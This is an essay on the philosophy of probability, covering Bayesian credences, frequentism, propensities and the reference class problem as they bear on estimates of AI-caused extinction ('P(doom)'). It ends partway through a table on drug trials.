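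Yudkowsky adopted this outlook in a long series of essays, now on LessWrong, that he wrote between 2007 and 2009. On this view, if two people have shared all their evidence and one still says 10% while the other says one in a million, at least one of them has made a mistake, so they have a reason to keep arguing. But nobody has a general method for finding the correct prior, as the cube factory shows, so each can go on believing that the other is mistaken.

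### Probability in the mind

Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency. He coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for treating a fact about one's own knowledge as a fact about the thing itself. Yudkowsky's *Probability is in the Mind* (2008) illustrates the fallacy with a coin that you know is biased, but not which way. You toss it and cover it with your hand. Yudkowsky's frequentist says that the probability of heads can be anything except 0.5, while his Bayesian says it is 0.5 because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics might predict the toss with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky denies that either number is the coin's "real probability".

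He also uses a puzzle about a mathematician with two children. Four combinations are equally probable: two boys, two girls, an older boy with a younger girl, and an older girl with a younger boy. If you ask whether at least one child is a boy and she says yes, three combinations remain, and the probability of two boys is 1/3. If you ask whether the older child is a boy and she says yes, two remain, and the probability is 1/2. The probabilities differ because you have learned different things about the same children.

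On this view, one-off events pose no special problem, since even a coin toss has a probability only for someone who doesn't know how it will land. But the essay is unfair to strict frequentists. Von Mises would have refused to give this single toss any probability, instead of insisting on one other than 0.5. A reader commented on the essay that probability based on ignorance could coexist with a kind that is part of the world itself, as quantum physics may require. That seems right, though someone who reports a credence in extinction needs only the first kind.

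In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky added a rule against certainty. He followed Jaynes in measuring belief by the logarithm of the odds, in decibels:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(odds)

| Probability | Odds | Decibels, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −40 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −20 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | +40 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which on this scale means adding decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if a claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, enough to move someone from 0.01% to about 1%. Going from 10% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% would take about 50 decibels, or evidence some 90,000 times more probable if the world is heading for extinction than if it isn't. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can justify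 them.

Yudkowsky admits that dropping 0 and 1 as probabilities would mean re-proving the theorems that rely on probabilities adding up to 1. Under the standard axioms, "AI will cause extinction or it won't" has probability 1, and there seems little to gain from denying it. Avoiding 0 and 1 is much better as advice about claims that could turn out either way, because anyone who starts at exactly 0% on extinction can never move from there by Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence.

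### From an ideal agent to a habit of conversation

Yudkowsky advised against stating a numerical probability in most cases. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he wrote that a baseball player does better to catch the ball than to calculate where it will land. The laws of probability still apply to the player, but the calculations are usually too hard for people to do. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote, and he preferred words like "maybe" and "probably" in his own essays.

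Yudkowsky was responding to a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker put the chance of an error in the safety papers at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the machine would destroy the world, given an error, also at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the two gives at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted the reasoning in words but objected to the "air of authority" that the invented figures gave it. He thought people should debate whether to ban, as a general rule, physics experiments whose safety nobody can prove, since no further paper could answer the worry that the papers are wrong.

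He also admitted that his judgments were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because changing one number to fit the other would make his beliefs more consistent but no more accurate.

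Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends the habit of stating numbers more fully in *Bayesian Mindset*. He writes that the theorems about rational choice show only that an ideal agent acts as if it were maximising expected value, much as people eat a fairly steady number of calories without counting them. He takes this as a hint that any decision could, with enough effort, be translated into probabilities and values. He suggests asking what observable events an opinion predicts, how probable they are and how much they matter.

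To get a probability, he uses a ticket like de Finetti's, with a prize of $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He wouldn't pay $80 for it or sell it for $20, so his credence is between 20% and 80%, and he says that 50% "wouldn't be too crazy". Taking the midpoint isn't part of the theory, though, and someone who heard only the 50% wouldn't know how wide the range was.

Karnofsky's case for stating numbers is largely about how people argue. He quotes a debate in the US House of Representatives in which one side talks about suffering families and the other about the wages of future generations. He can't tell whether they disagree about what the spending will do or about who matters more. He argues that if both sides gave probabilities for definite outcomes, they would have to show which it was, and anyone could check later who had predicted better. He thinks two people whose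 numbers differ should share their evidence and move towards each other. If they still disagree, they can bet or write down both forecasts. Bayes' rule plays little part in this, and Karnofsky says he has seen few people use it explicitly on such questions. By "Bayesian" he mainly means being willing to give a probability based only on one's own judgement.

The theorems give this practice less support than its name suggests. Someone who can't do everything an ideal agent does won't necessarily get closer to the ideal by copying one part of it. For example, a tourist who can't read the timetable should find out what the columns mean before estimating the chance of a train. Karnofsky describes the mindset as an early-stage idea with a thin track record. The evidence he offers for it is that people can quickly learn to be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often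 such predictions come true.

He also describes "modesty probabilities", a side effect of the rule against certainty. People say 1% or 10% for something they consider almost impossible, because they don't trust themselves to go lower. A P(doom) of 10% may therefore come from someone with a detailed story about how AI kills everyone, or from someone who has no such story but doesn't like to rule it out.

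### Scott Alexander's defence

Alexander wrote *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* in 2024, promising to go over the subject "one more depressing, fruitless time". The simplest of his five arguments is that numbers are more informative than words. People could be called "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would need new physics. He argues that inventing more phrases to mark the difference only produces a vaguer version of a percentage scale. He answers the charge of false precision by saying that events to which the best forecasters give a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

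That finding comes from forecasts that could later be scored, so it doesn't justify stating a P(doom) to two digits. But the argument for using numbers doesn't depend on that precision, because "a small but serious chance" could mean 1% or 20%, and people who agree on the phrase may disagree about the probability by a factor of twenty.

Alexander uses his three coins to argue that 50% describes a balance of outcomes, not an amount of knowledge. He adds that ordinary language works the same way. A doctor can answer no when asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and give the same answer about drinking monkey blood because nobody has ever suggested it. Alexander is right about a single toss, but the difference in knowledge affects how the probability changes with more evidence. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still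 1/2 if you know the coin is fair, but 11/12 if you started by treating every possible bias as equally probable. Someone deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence therefore needs to know how easily a credence would change. Alexander has little patience with people who demand "meta-probabilities", but ordinary Bayesian theory covers how credences respond to evidence, and a speaker could supply that information along with a probability.

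Alexander's third argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, that number has properties that 38% lacks. It is well calibrated, it is close to the estimates that markets and other good forecasters would produce, it changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who guessed. Alexander thinks a number with all the properties of a probability should be called one. He tells anyone with a metaphysical objection that they can call it a "shmrobability" instead, and he puts his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

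Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, disputes what such records show. His letter *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* reproduces Alexander's results for 2019:

| Alexander's stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 60% | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 70% | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| 80% | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| 90% | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

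Alexander got 86 of the 109 predictions right, and he would have been expected to get about 80 if he were perfectly calibrated. Masrani comments that this measures Alexander's calibration, not anything about the future. A few hundred history or geography questions from a pub quiz book would have shown the same thing without a year's wait.

A subjective Bayesian can agree that the record is about Alexander, since a credence is a fact about the person who holds it. The trader who follows good forecasters still makes more money. It is harder to tell which other kinds of question the record applies to. Someone who is well calibrated about next year's elections may be badly calibrated about human extinction, and AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction are far from converging the way good forecasts of an impeachment would.

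In his fourth argument, Alexander responds to the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says a probability is the result of reasoning, whether that took hundreds of hours or two seconds. He compares citing Bengio's 20% for a global catastrophe to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that an expert has found some arguments convincing, and can then read them, though the citation isn't itself an argument.

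Masrani tests this in his letter with an example from *The Precipice*, where Ord starts from an overall view among experts that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert who has read the literature, and that the chance is 0.00001%. He asks why his statement shouldn't count as a reason if Ord's does. A survey of many experts is better evidence than a number one person made up, but it is weaker evidence when the experts disagree widely and have no track record on similar questions. Both problems are worse for AI than for climate science.

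Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about Mars landings or impeachment, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He says that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%. He argues that this can sound absurd because you do know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

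This is the principle of indifference again, and applying it to two related questions can force an unreasonable answer to a third. Suppose someone knows nothing about AI and gives 50% to its causing extinction by 2050 and, for the same reason, 50% to its causing extinction by 2100. By the axioms of probability, they must then give 0% to extinction between those dates, even though they know just as little about that period. Alexander's mystery process avoids this because he has assigned the labels "heads" and "tails" arbitrarily and keeps the assignment secret, so you know that neither label favours either outcome. There is no such symmetry between "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world". A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, makes the general point that spreading belief evenly is harmless when there are few possibilities, but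 that with a great many, any way of spreading it brings in unintended assumptions.

Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on the 50%, because nobody is completely ignorant about AI. But a forecaster can't start at 50% and adjust, so their number has to come from what they know. If they know little, it may largely reflect how they framed the question.

### Doubts among people who know the theory

The same participant, partly in jest, calls frequentism "much more correct" than Jaynes's Bayesianism. They use "frequentism" to mean taking a method that a computer can run and studying how well it performs. Jaynes told people how to reason with unlimited computation, but the participant says that Bayesian methods in machine learning need far more computing power for the same or worse results. The other participant replies that machine learning researchers are on course to build something that kills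 everyone, partly because they don't understand how their methods generalise, so the field's success is hardly a victory for frequentism. The two participants end by agreeing that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, also on LessWrong, questions the emphasis on coherence. Suppose a programmer writes software to estimate the strength of gravity from falling objects and tests it on simulated data, where the right answer is known. If the program's "95%" intervals contain the right answer only 1% of the time, an engineer will conclude that it has a bug, even if its reasoning is coherent. The post argues for judging reasoners by whether they get closer to the truth as data accumulate and whether their probabilities match what happens. Coherence guarantees neither, and a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated even when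 the forecasts are terrible.

The post acknowledges that the best reply comes from the "complete class" theorems. The theorems show that, under certain conditions, for any method of making decisions from data, there is a Bayesian method that does at least as well whatever the truth is. But its prior needn't represent anybody's knowledge. In many problems, a method that ignores the data and always gives the same answer also meets this standard, because nothing can beat it in the one case where that answer is exactly right.

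This is a strong criticism of coherence as the main test of good reasoning, but calibration and convergence on the truth are hard to use for assessing a P(doom) because both need many observations. Coherence is a low standard, but a single estimate of the probability of extinction can at least be tested against it.

### The critical rationalists

Masrani wants to do without credences except where data or simulations constrain them. He works on Bayesian methods in machine learning and says he is no frequentist. In another letter, *Probabilities Without Measurements*, he worries that a Bayesian who has no data can always substitute beliefs and carry on calculating. In *The Credence Assumption*, he attacks Yudkowsky's comparison of the rules of rationality with the second law of thermodynamics. He argues that people can't opt out of a physical law but are free to reject the assumptions behind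 a theorem, and that no law of physics requires uncertainty to be expressed as a single number. That is correct, and Keynes's doubts raise much the same problem for Cox's argument.

Masrani proposes replacing credences with critical rationalism, Karl Popper's philosophy that knowledge grows through guesswork and criticism. He says people should make decisions by thinking up options, criticising them as hard as they can, inventing better ones and choosing whatever survives. When a friend was wondering whether to quit a job, Masrani asked about going part-time or taking leave instead of weighing quitting against staying. A calculation over only those two options would never have produced the alternatives he raised.

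Alexander had once imagined a president who learns that a saucer-shaped craft is approaching Earth. The president will put the army on alert but not the banana plantations, and Alexander says this implies that the president thinks aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president rejects the plantation idea simply because it wouldn't accomplish anything. But it is hard to see why it wouldn't, unless aliens are unlikely to want bananas. Masrani has shown that the president doesn't need a number, but not that the president makes no judgement of probability.

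Questions of degree are also hard to settle by criticism. Karnofsky considers paying $10 for travel insurance that would refund a $500 fare. On expected value, the insurance is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 2%. Arguing about the merits of insurance won't settle the matter without some estimate of that chance. Masrani accepts expected value as one form of criticism where the options and values are clear and the choice comes up repeatedly. He also thinks the danger from AI deserves time and money, because Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised his initial decision to do nothing. Their criticism is a reason to spend something, but a government also has to decide how much to spend and what to take the money from.

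Masrani accepts forecasts of comets and volcanoes but rejects forecasts of anything that depends on future knowledge, including superintelligent AI. This seems too strict. Drug companies can't know what their researchers will discover, but they have long records of how many candidate drugs succeed. Masrani's objection is stronger where no such record exists.

Ben Chugg, Masrani's friend and podcast co-host, builds on Masrani's work in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. It is an obvious target for critics of credences because its calculations may multiply a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives, so an invented probability can decide the result. Neither side has persuaded the other much. At the end of a long correspondence with a defender of credences, Masrani described what remained as "closer to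 disinterest than disagreement" in *Closing thoughts (Vaden)*.

### Numbers in front of a wider public

In September 2026, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% took the habit of putting numbers on beliefs well beyond LessWrong. The following month, Harford called P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" and suggested that it was a way to avoid thinking through the complications by making up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. Yudkowsky had made almost the same complaint about the collider in 2008.

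The usual rationalist answer is that a probability only reports what the speaker believes. Valentine (2026) considers this inadequate in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, a post on LessWrong itself. Most of the probabilities that ordinary people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure, so when an expert at an AI company says 20%, people will assume that number does too. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admitted to guessing, you would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

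This is a fair objection to how people use the numbers, but not to Alexander's account of what they mean. Valentine's most accurate alternative is to say that there are no good models, that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, and that the speaker would say 20% if forced to choose. But journalists are likely to quote only the 20%. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids that problem but gives up the precision that Alexander values. Valentine also suggests quoting the median answer from a survey of researchers. The median is at least a documented fact, but each answer may be the same kind of guess.

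## Probability as frequency, and the choice of reference class

The frequentist definition of probability depends on what counts as a long run of repeated trials. The logician John Venn worked out an answer in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and von Mises gave it an exact mathematical form in 1919.

### Series and collectives

Venn began with a series of similar cases, such as men aged fifty, of whom eight in ten live another eleven years. Nobody can tell which men will die, but the proportion becomes steadier as the number of men grows. He noticed that only games of chance seem to have proportions that stay fixed permanently. Death rates drift as sanitation and habits change, and the number of duels or witchcraft accusations may look steady for a few decades before falling to almost nothing. To say that a proportion approaches a limit, Venn had to assume that present conditions would last.

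Von Mises replaced the series with an idealised object, the collective. As von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, told an audience of statisticians in 1940, a collective is an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions. The first is that the proportion of each result approaches a limit, which is its probability:

P(A) = limit, as n grows without end, of (number of times A occurs in the first n trials) / n

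The second condition is randomness. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each digit has a limiting proportion of 1/2, but anyone who bets on 1 at every even-numbered place always wins. Von Mises therefore considered rules for selecting trials, such as "keep only the trials that follow two losses". A rule may use a trial's position and the earlier results, but not the result of the trial itself. In a collective, no such rule changes the limiting proportions, so no betting system can work. Arthur Copeland and Abraham Wald showed that this condition is consistent as long as the set of rules is countable, meaning that the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

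Defining probability as a limiting frequency requires an infinite sequence, which nobody has ever observed. Von Mises answered that nobody has observed an infinite straight line either, and geometry is still useful. The analogy is limited, because we can't infer from the definition alone what to expect in any finite record. A sequence of zeros and ones can begin with a million zeros and still have a limiting proportion of 1/2 for each digit. Frequentists have to add that the proportions in real sequences usually become stable fairly soon, and they know this only from experience.

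### Mr. X and Napoleon

Von Mises refused to give a single person a probability of death, and he used an example from life insurance to explain why. Among men whom insurers had accepted before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium, a proportion of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Mr. X is one of these men and has just turned forty. Yap's *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* quotes von Mises as calling it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X has a 0.011 probability of dying in the coming year.

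His reason is that Mr. X also belongs to other groups, whose death rates may be quite different. A wider group includes similar women, and a narrower one includes only the married men. Adding facts about Mr. X shrinks the group until he is its only member, and he will either die that year or not, so this never produces a rate of his own. The figure of 0.011 therefore describes the group. Yap, who teaches statistics, concludes that a statement like "You have a 60% probability of developing diabetes" is about a group of people, and that whoever makes it should say which group.

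The philosopher Broad (1937) pointed out in a review of von Mises's work that, on this definition, even a die has no probability of landing on six on one particular throw. A strict frequentist's objection to P(doom) therefore applies to any single event and doesn't depend on anything about AI. Von Mises also refused to calculate the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. He didn't mind people using "probable" loosely in conversation, but he denied that the mathematics of probability applies to such cases.

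He also accepted Bayes' rule wherever the prior is itself a frequency, as when somebody picks an urn at random from a large stock of urns with known contents and then draws a ball from it. He thought the hostility of some statisticians to Bayesian methods was "completely unfounded". But to apply the rule to extinction on his terms, a forecaster would need a large stock of worlds and the proportion of them that end in extinction.

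This position is consistent, but Mr. X has to decide whether to buy life insurance this year, and he will live through the year only once. Von Mises can tell the insurer what to charge, but he can't explain why a fact about a group should matter to Mr. X. Almost everybody thinks it should, including Salmon, who demands that probability be a guide to life.

### Propensities

Popper had once been a frequentist. In 1957 he published a different theory, citing the interpretation of quantum theory and flaws he had found in his own treatment of single events (quoted in Del Santo, 2018). When physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, they can't predict where the next electron will land, but quantum theory gives it a probability of landing in each place. Popper took these probabilities to be physical properties of the whole experimental arrangement, as real as Newton's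 forces, and called them propensities.

On Popper's theory, the next throw of a fair die has a probability of 1/6 of landing on six, even if somebody melts the die immediately afterwards. *Single-case probabilities* (1991) defends the theory as the only objective account that makes proper sense of such statements, and applies it to single trials and long runs alike. On this view, extinction by AI could have an objective chance right now that nobody knows. If one person put it at 10% and another at 1%, both could be wrong.

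Propensity is hard to define. Popper first proposed that an arrangement has a propensity of 1/6 to produce a six if many repetitions would produce a six about one-sixth of the time. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that repetition doesn't guarantee this frequency, because a fair die could land on six every time. Popper could reply that this is extremely improbable, but then he would be using probability to explain probability.

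Popper's other answer was that a propensity is the strength of a tendency in the single trial. This avoids the circle, but the strength cannot be measured when the trial happens only once. The electron is an easier case because physicists have tested the theory on enormous numbers of other electrons. No theory tested as thoroughly gives a civilisation's propensity to survive its own inventions. This is the main difficulty with using propensities for one-off events, since believing that extinction has an objective chance does not help anyone estimate it.

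*The propensity theory* (2007) discusses two further problems. The first, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that propensities run forwards in time, but conditional probabilities don't have to. Faulty wiring can have a propensity to start a fire, but a fire has no propensity to have made the wiring faulty. Yet the insurer can calculate from its files a 60% probability that a warehouse that burned had faulty wiring, so some probabilities can't be propensities. The second problem is deciding which features of an arrangement have to stay the same for another trial to count as a repetition, which is close to von Mises's problem with Mr. X.

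### What to say after no trials

Suppose that n similar warehouses have stood for thirty years and none has burned. A frequentist can still set an upper limit on the rate of fires. If the rate is p and the fires are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 100 warehouses without a fire, the upper bound is about 3%.

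The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula for the probability that the next case will be a fire. After s fires in n cases it is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so after none it is:

1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It follows from treating every rate as equally probable at the start, and it gave the figure of 1,001/10,002 for the insurer's next warehouse. We can see where the n + 2 comes from by treating the unknown rate as a point placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another random point, and a fire occurs if it falls to the left of the rate. After n trials and no fires, all n trial points are to the right of the rate, so the n + 1 points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any gap, because all the points were placed in the same way, and only the leftmost gap means a fire.

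| Cases, with no fires | 95% interval for the rate | Laplace's probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0 to 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 0 to 26% | 8% |
| 1 | 0 to 95% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 50% |

The middle column uses the exact formula because 3/n is a poor approximation when there are very few cases. Von Mises noted in his lecture that Bayesian estimates and confidence intervals give essentially the same results when there are many observations.

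The two schools disagree about the bottom row, where n is 0. There (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every rate below 100%, so the record rules out no rate and the frequentist's interval is the whole range from 0 to 1. A frequentist can stop there, without giving a single number. A Bayesian using Laplace's rule gives 1/2. Bayesians with other priors may give other numbers, but each will give one, and it will come entirely from the prior. If a trial means a civilisation that has built AI far more capable than itself, P(doom) belongs in this row.

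The prior can still matter further up the table, because a record without any events gives little information about how small the rate is. Suppose somebody's prior is equivalent to having already seen one fire in a million cases. After 100 more cases without a fire, their probability for the next one is 1 in 1,000,100, whereas Laplace's is 1 in 102. Both are below the frequentist's limit of 3%.

Von Mises did not believe a probability of 1/2 could come from ignorance. He agreed that most people, asked for the centre of gravity of an unknown cube, would say it is probably in the middle. But he thought they would say so because they had seen many other cubes, most of them fairly regular.

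Venn had a different complaint about Laplace's rule, and asked what would count as the same thing happening again. If something happened in the only case observed so far, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that it will happen in the next. The economist Stanley Jevons accepted this for a person who sees a shark for the first time and notices a little pilot fish beside it, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one. But somebody has to decide what a trial is before applying the rule, including whether the fish has to swim in front of the shark, at the same distance, and in the same ocean and season.

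### One warehouse, several rates

Venn met the same difficulty with people. He imagined a man called John Smith, who has tuberculosis and was born in a northern climate, and asked which statistics to use for him. *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Venn as saying there are "no logical grounds" for choosing one of Smith's groups over another. Philosophers now call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases that somebody counts an event with when applying a frequency to it.

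The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's remedy was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Suppose that 10% of all warehouses burn within thirty years, compared with 20% of timber warehouses and 4% of warehouses with sprinklers. The insurer has to price cover for a timber warehouse with sprinklers, and the records contain three of those, none of which burned. This is the most relevant class, but three cases are compatible with any rate up to 63%. A narrower class fits the building better but contains less data. If the class is this one building over the next thirty years, the insurer has no cases at all, as in the bottom row of the table.

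Insurers can tolerate this because the larger classes give figures between 4% and 20%, and the company can change its premiums as claims come in. The possible figures for extinction by AI are much further apart. The two computer scientists who object to using P(doom) in policy base their objection partly on this wide range, and Alexander, who defends such numbers, illustrates it most clearly.

Alexander's example is in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. Alexander first counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. He then counts about a dozen cases of an intelligent species giving rise to a more intelligent one, beginning with *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis*, and says that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. He puts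 the two rates at about 0% and about 100%. The rule of succession gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next invention will kill humanity, and 13/14, or about 93%, that the next successor species will wipe out its predecessor.

Random variation can't explain this gap. The 95% interval is 0 to 3% for the inventions and 78% to 100% for the species. Intervals of this kind allow for chance within a class but not for having chosen the wrong class. Counting another hundred harmless inventions would only widen the gap between the two intervals.

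Both counts have serious flaws. The second is a rhetorical device, not settled palaeoanthropology. No earlier species built its successor, several of them lived at the same time for very long periods, and researchers still dispute why many of them disappeared. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and many people today carry some of their DNA. Even the number of species depends on how researchers divide up the fossils. The first count has a subtler flaw. If an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who counts will find zero. Arguably, this makes the count weaker evidence than a hundred warehouses that didn't burn.

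Someone who sees merit in both classes might take a weighted average. A P(doom) of 10% corresponds to a weight of about 10% on the successor species and 90% on the inventions. Alexander's figure in this essay, 33%, corresponds to a weight of about 35% on the species. But there is no record from which to calculate the weight. It depends on one's opinion about whether advanced AI is more like a new tool or a new species, which is much of what people were already arguing about.

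### Reference class tennis

People on LessWrong call this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis", and Alexander repeats the community's advice that the only way to win is not to play. Yudkowsky used the name in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a post about AI that could repeatedly improve itself. The "outside view" is a forecast based on the results of similar past cases, ignoring the details of the present one.

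One LessWrong user had classed the belief in such AI with other beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had allegedly ever been right. The economist Robin Hanson preferred a class of four events that each began a faster kind of growth: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he projected that the next change would make the economy double every week or two, instead of roughly every 15 years. If forced to choose a class, Yudkowsky would have picked the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, and concluded that people who expect things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". He observed that, whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one class and not the others.

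Yudkowsky accepted some forecasts from past cases. Students who plan to finish an essay ten days early typically finish one day early, and a student with such a record will probably do so again, however good this month's plan sounds. He accepted this forecast because the old cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had already told Hanson that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning separate draws from the same source, and that no such data exist for the arrival of AI.

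This is nearly von Mises's requirement, though Yudkowsky did more than any other writer to spread Bayesianism among people worried about AI. When the requirement isn't met, von Mises would give no probability, whereas Yudkowsky turned to reasoning about causes, which he said would yield only "weak, vague predictions". Cosmos Institute now puts his P(doom) at roughly 95% to 100%, so he evidently came to think that such reasoning can support much stronger predictions.

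Hanson didn't accept Yudkowsky's requirement. He replied in 2005 that the article they were discussing never mentioned it, and in the comments on the later post he objected that he had engaged with many other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. His best point was that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too. Somebody who reasons about causes also relies on these words picking out things that behave alike, so both sides should say how well their abstractions have worked before. The requirement also seems too strict as a general rule, since earlier epidemics and wars are of some use even though no two are draws from the same source. But another post, *Multitudinous outside views*, gives a reason for caution, pointing out that the best reference class for COVID-19 was clear only in retrospect.

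### Whose problem is it?

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem arises not just for frequentists but for every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide anyone, including any account of probabilities as credences that meets this condition. People who derive probabilities from equally possible cases have to choose a list of cases, and in the cube factory example, three lists gave three answers. People who believe in propensities have to say which features define the arrangement. Those who, like Keynes, see probability as a logical relation between a statement and some evidence have to say which evidence.

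The subjectivist seems to have an escape. John Smith has all his characteristics at once, and a Bayesian can take account of everything known about him without choosing a class. The timber warehouse with sprinklers shows how. The overall rate again gives prior odds of 1 to 9. The rate for timber warehouses is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so timber has a likelihood ratio of 9/4. The rate with sprinklers is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3/8. Multiplying everything together:

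1/9 × 9/4 × 3/8 = 3/32

Odds of 3 to 32 are a probability of about 9%. The insurer has used both facts without having to choose between classing the building as a timber warehouse and classing it as a warehouse with sprinklers.

The calculation assumes that sprinklers help as much in timber buildings as in others. If timber burns so fast that sprinklers make no difference, the right answer is 20%. The three similar warehouses in the records can't show which answer is right, so the insurer has to rely on judgement or on knowledge of how fires spread. Coherence permits either answer, and many others. Hájek's rejoinder is essentially that subjectivists can avoid the problem by asking only for coherence, but then the number need not reflect anything about the world, and it is hard to see why anybody else should be guided by it. If they also require credences to follow known frequencies, they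 have to say which frequencies, and so they face the reference class problem again.

Cosmos Institute applies this argument to P(doom). Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability. The essay concludes that if the speaker calls the number only a personal belief, it can't be wrong about the world and so tells us nothing about it. This goes too far, because a credence can rest on good or bad reasons, and a person who learns that fire engineers consider sprinklers useless in timber buildings has learned something about warehouses. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) has a better diagnosis. It grants that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, and says the real task is to understand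 which objective facts should constrain our credences.

When there are many forecasts, their outcomes can help with the reference class problem. An insurer that gives fire probabilities for thousands of warehouses can check them against the number of fires among timber buildings, buildings with sprinklers and many other groups, and correct the ones that are off. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem in this way but can't solve it for an individual case. A finite amount of data isn't enough to check every possible grouping, and extinction is only a single case.

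Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, an event has a probability only given some description of it. Alexander's two numbers do not contradict each other, because 1% is the probability of extinction given that AI is one more major invention, and 93% is the probability given that it is one more successor species. But AI may fit both descriptions, and a government still has to decide which number should influence its actions. Hájek concedes that his proposal leaves this question open.

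## What training in statistics and machine learning teaches about single events

Few working statisticians still follow von Mises. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) calls von Mises's theory "largely of historical interest". Most students of statistics instead learn methods from the 1930s with known error rates. These methods don't rule out giving a one-off event a probability, but students who learn them also learn to ask how often the method behind a number gets things right. Nobody can answer that question for an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI.

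### Guarantees about a procedure

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for rules that scientists could follow and seldom be wrong in the long run, rather than trying to judge whether each separate hypothesis is true. Suppose a company is testing a new drug against the null hypothesis that it doesn't work. Before the trial, the company fixes how much better than a placebo the drug has to perform for the result to count as "significant", usually so that a useless drug has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test's power is the chance that a drug that works will pass, and 80% is a common target. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for choosing between two exact hypotheses, the most powerful rule with a given rate of false alarms is to reject the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is high enough. Their rule needs no prior because it only compares this ratio with a threshold, whereas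 Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by it.

Suppose the company's records show that one in ten of its candidate drugs works. Out of 1,000 candidates, it can then expect these results:

| | Drug works | Drug doesn't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
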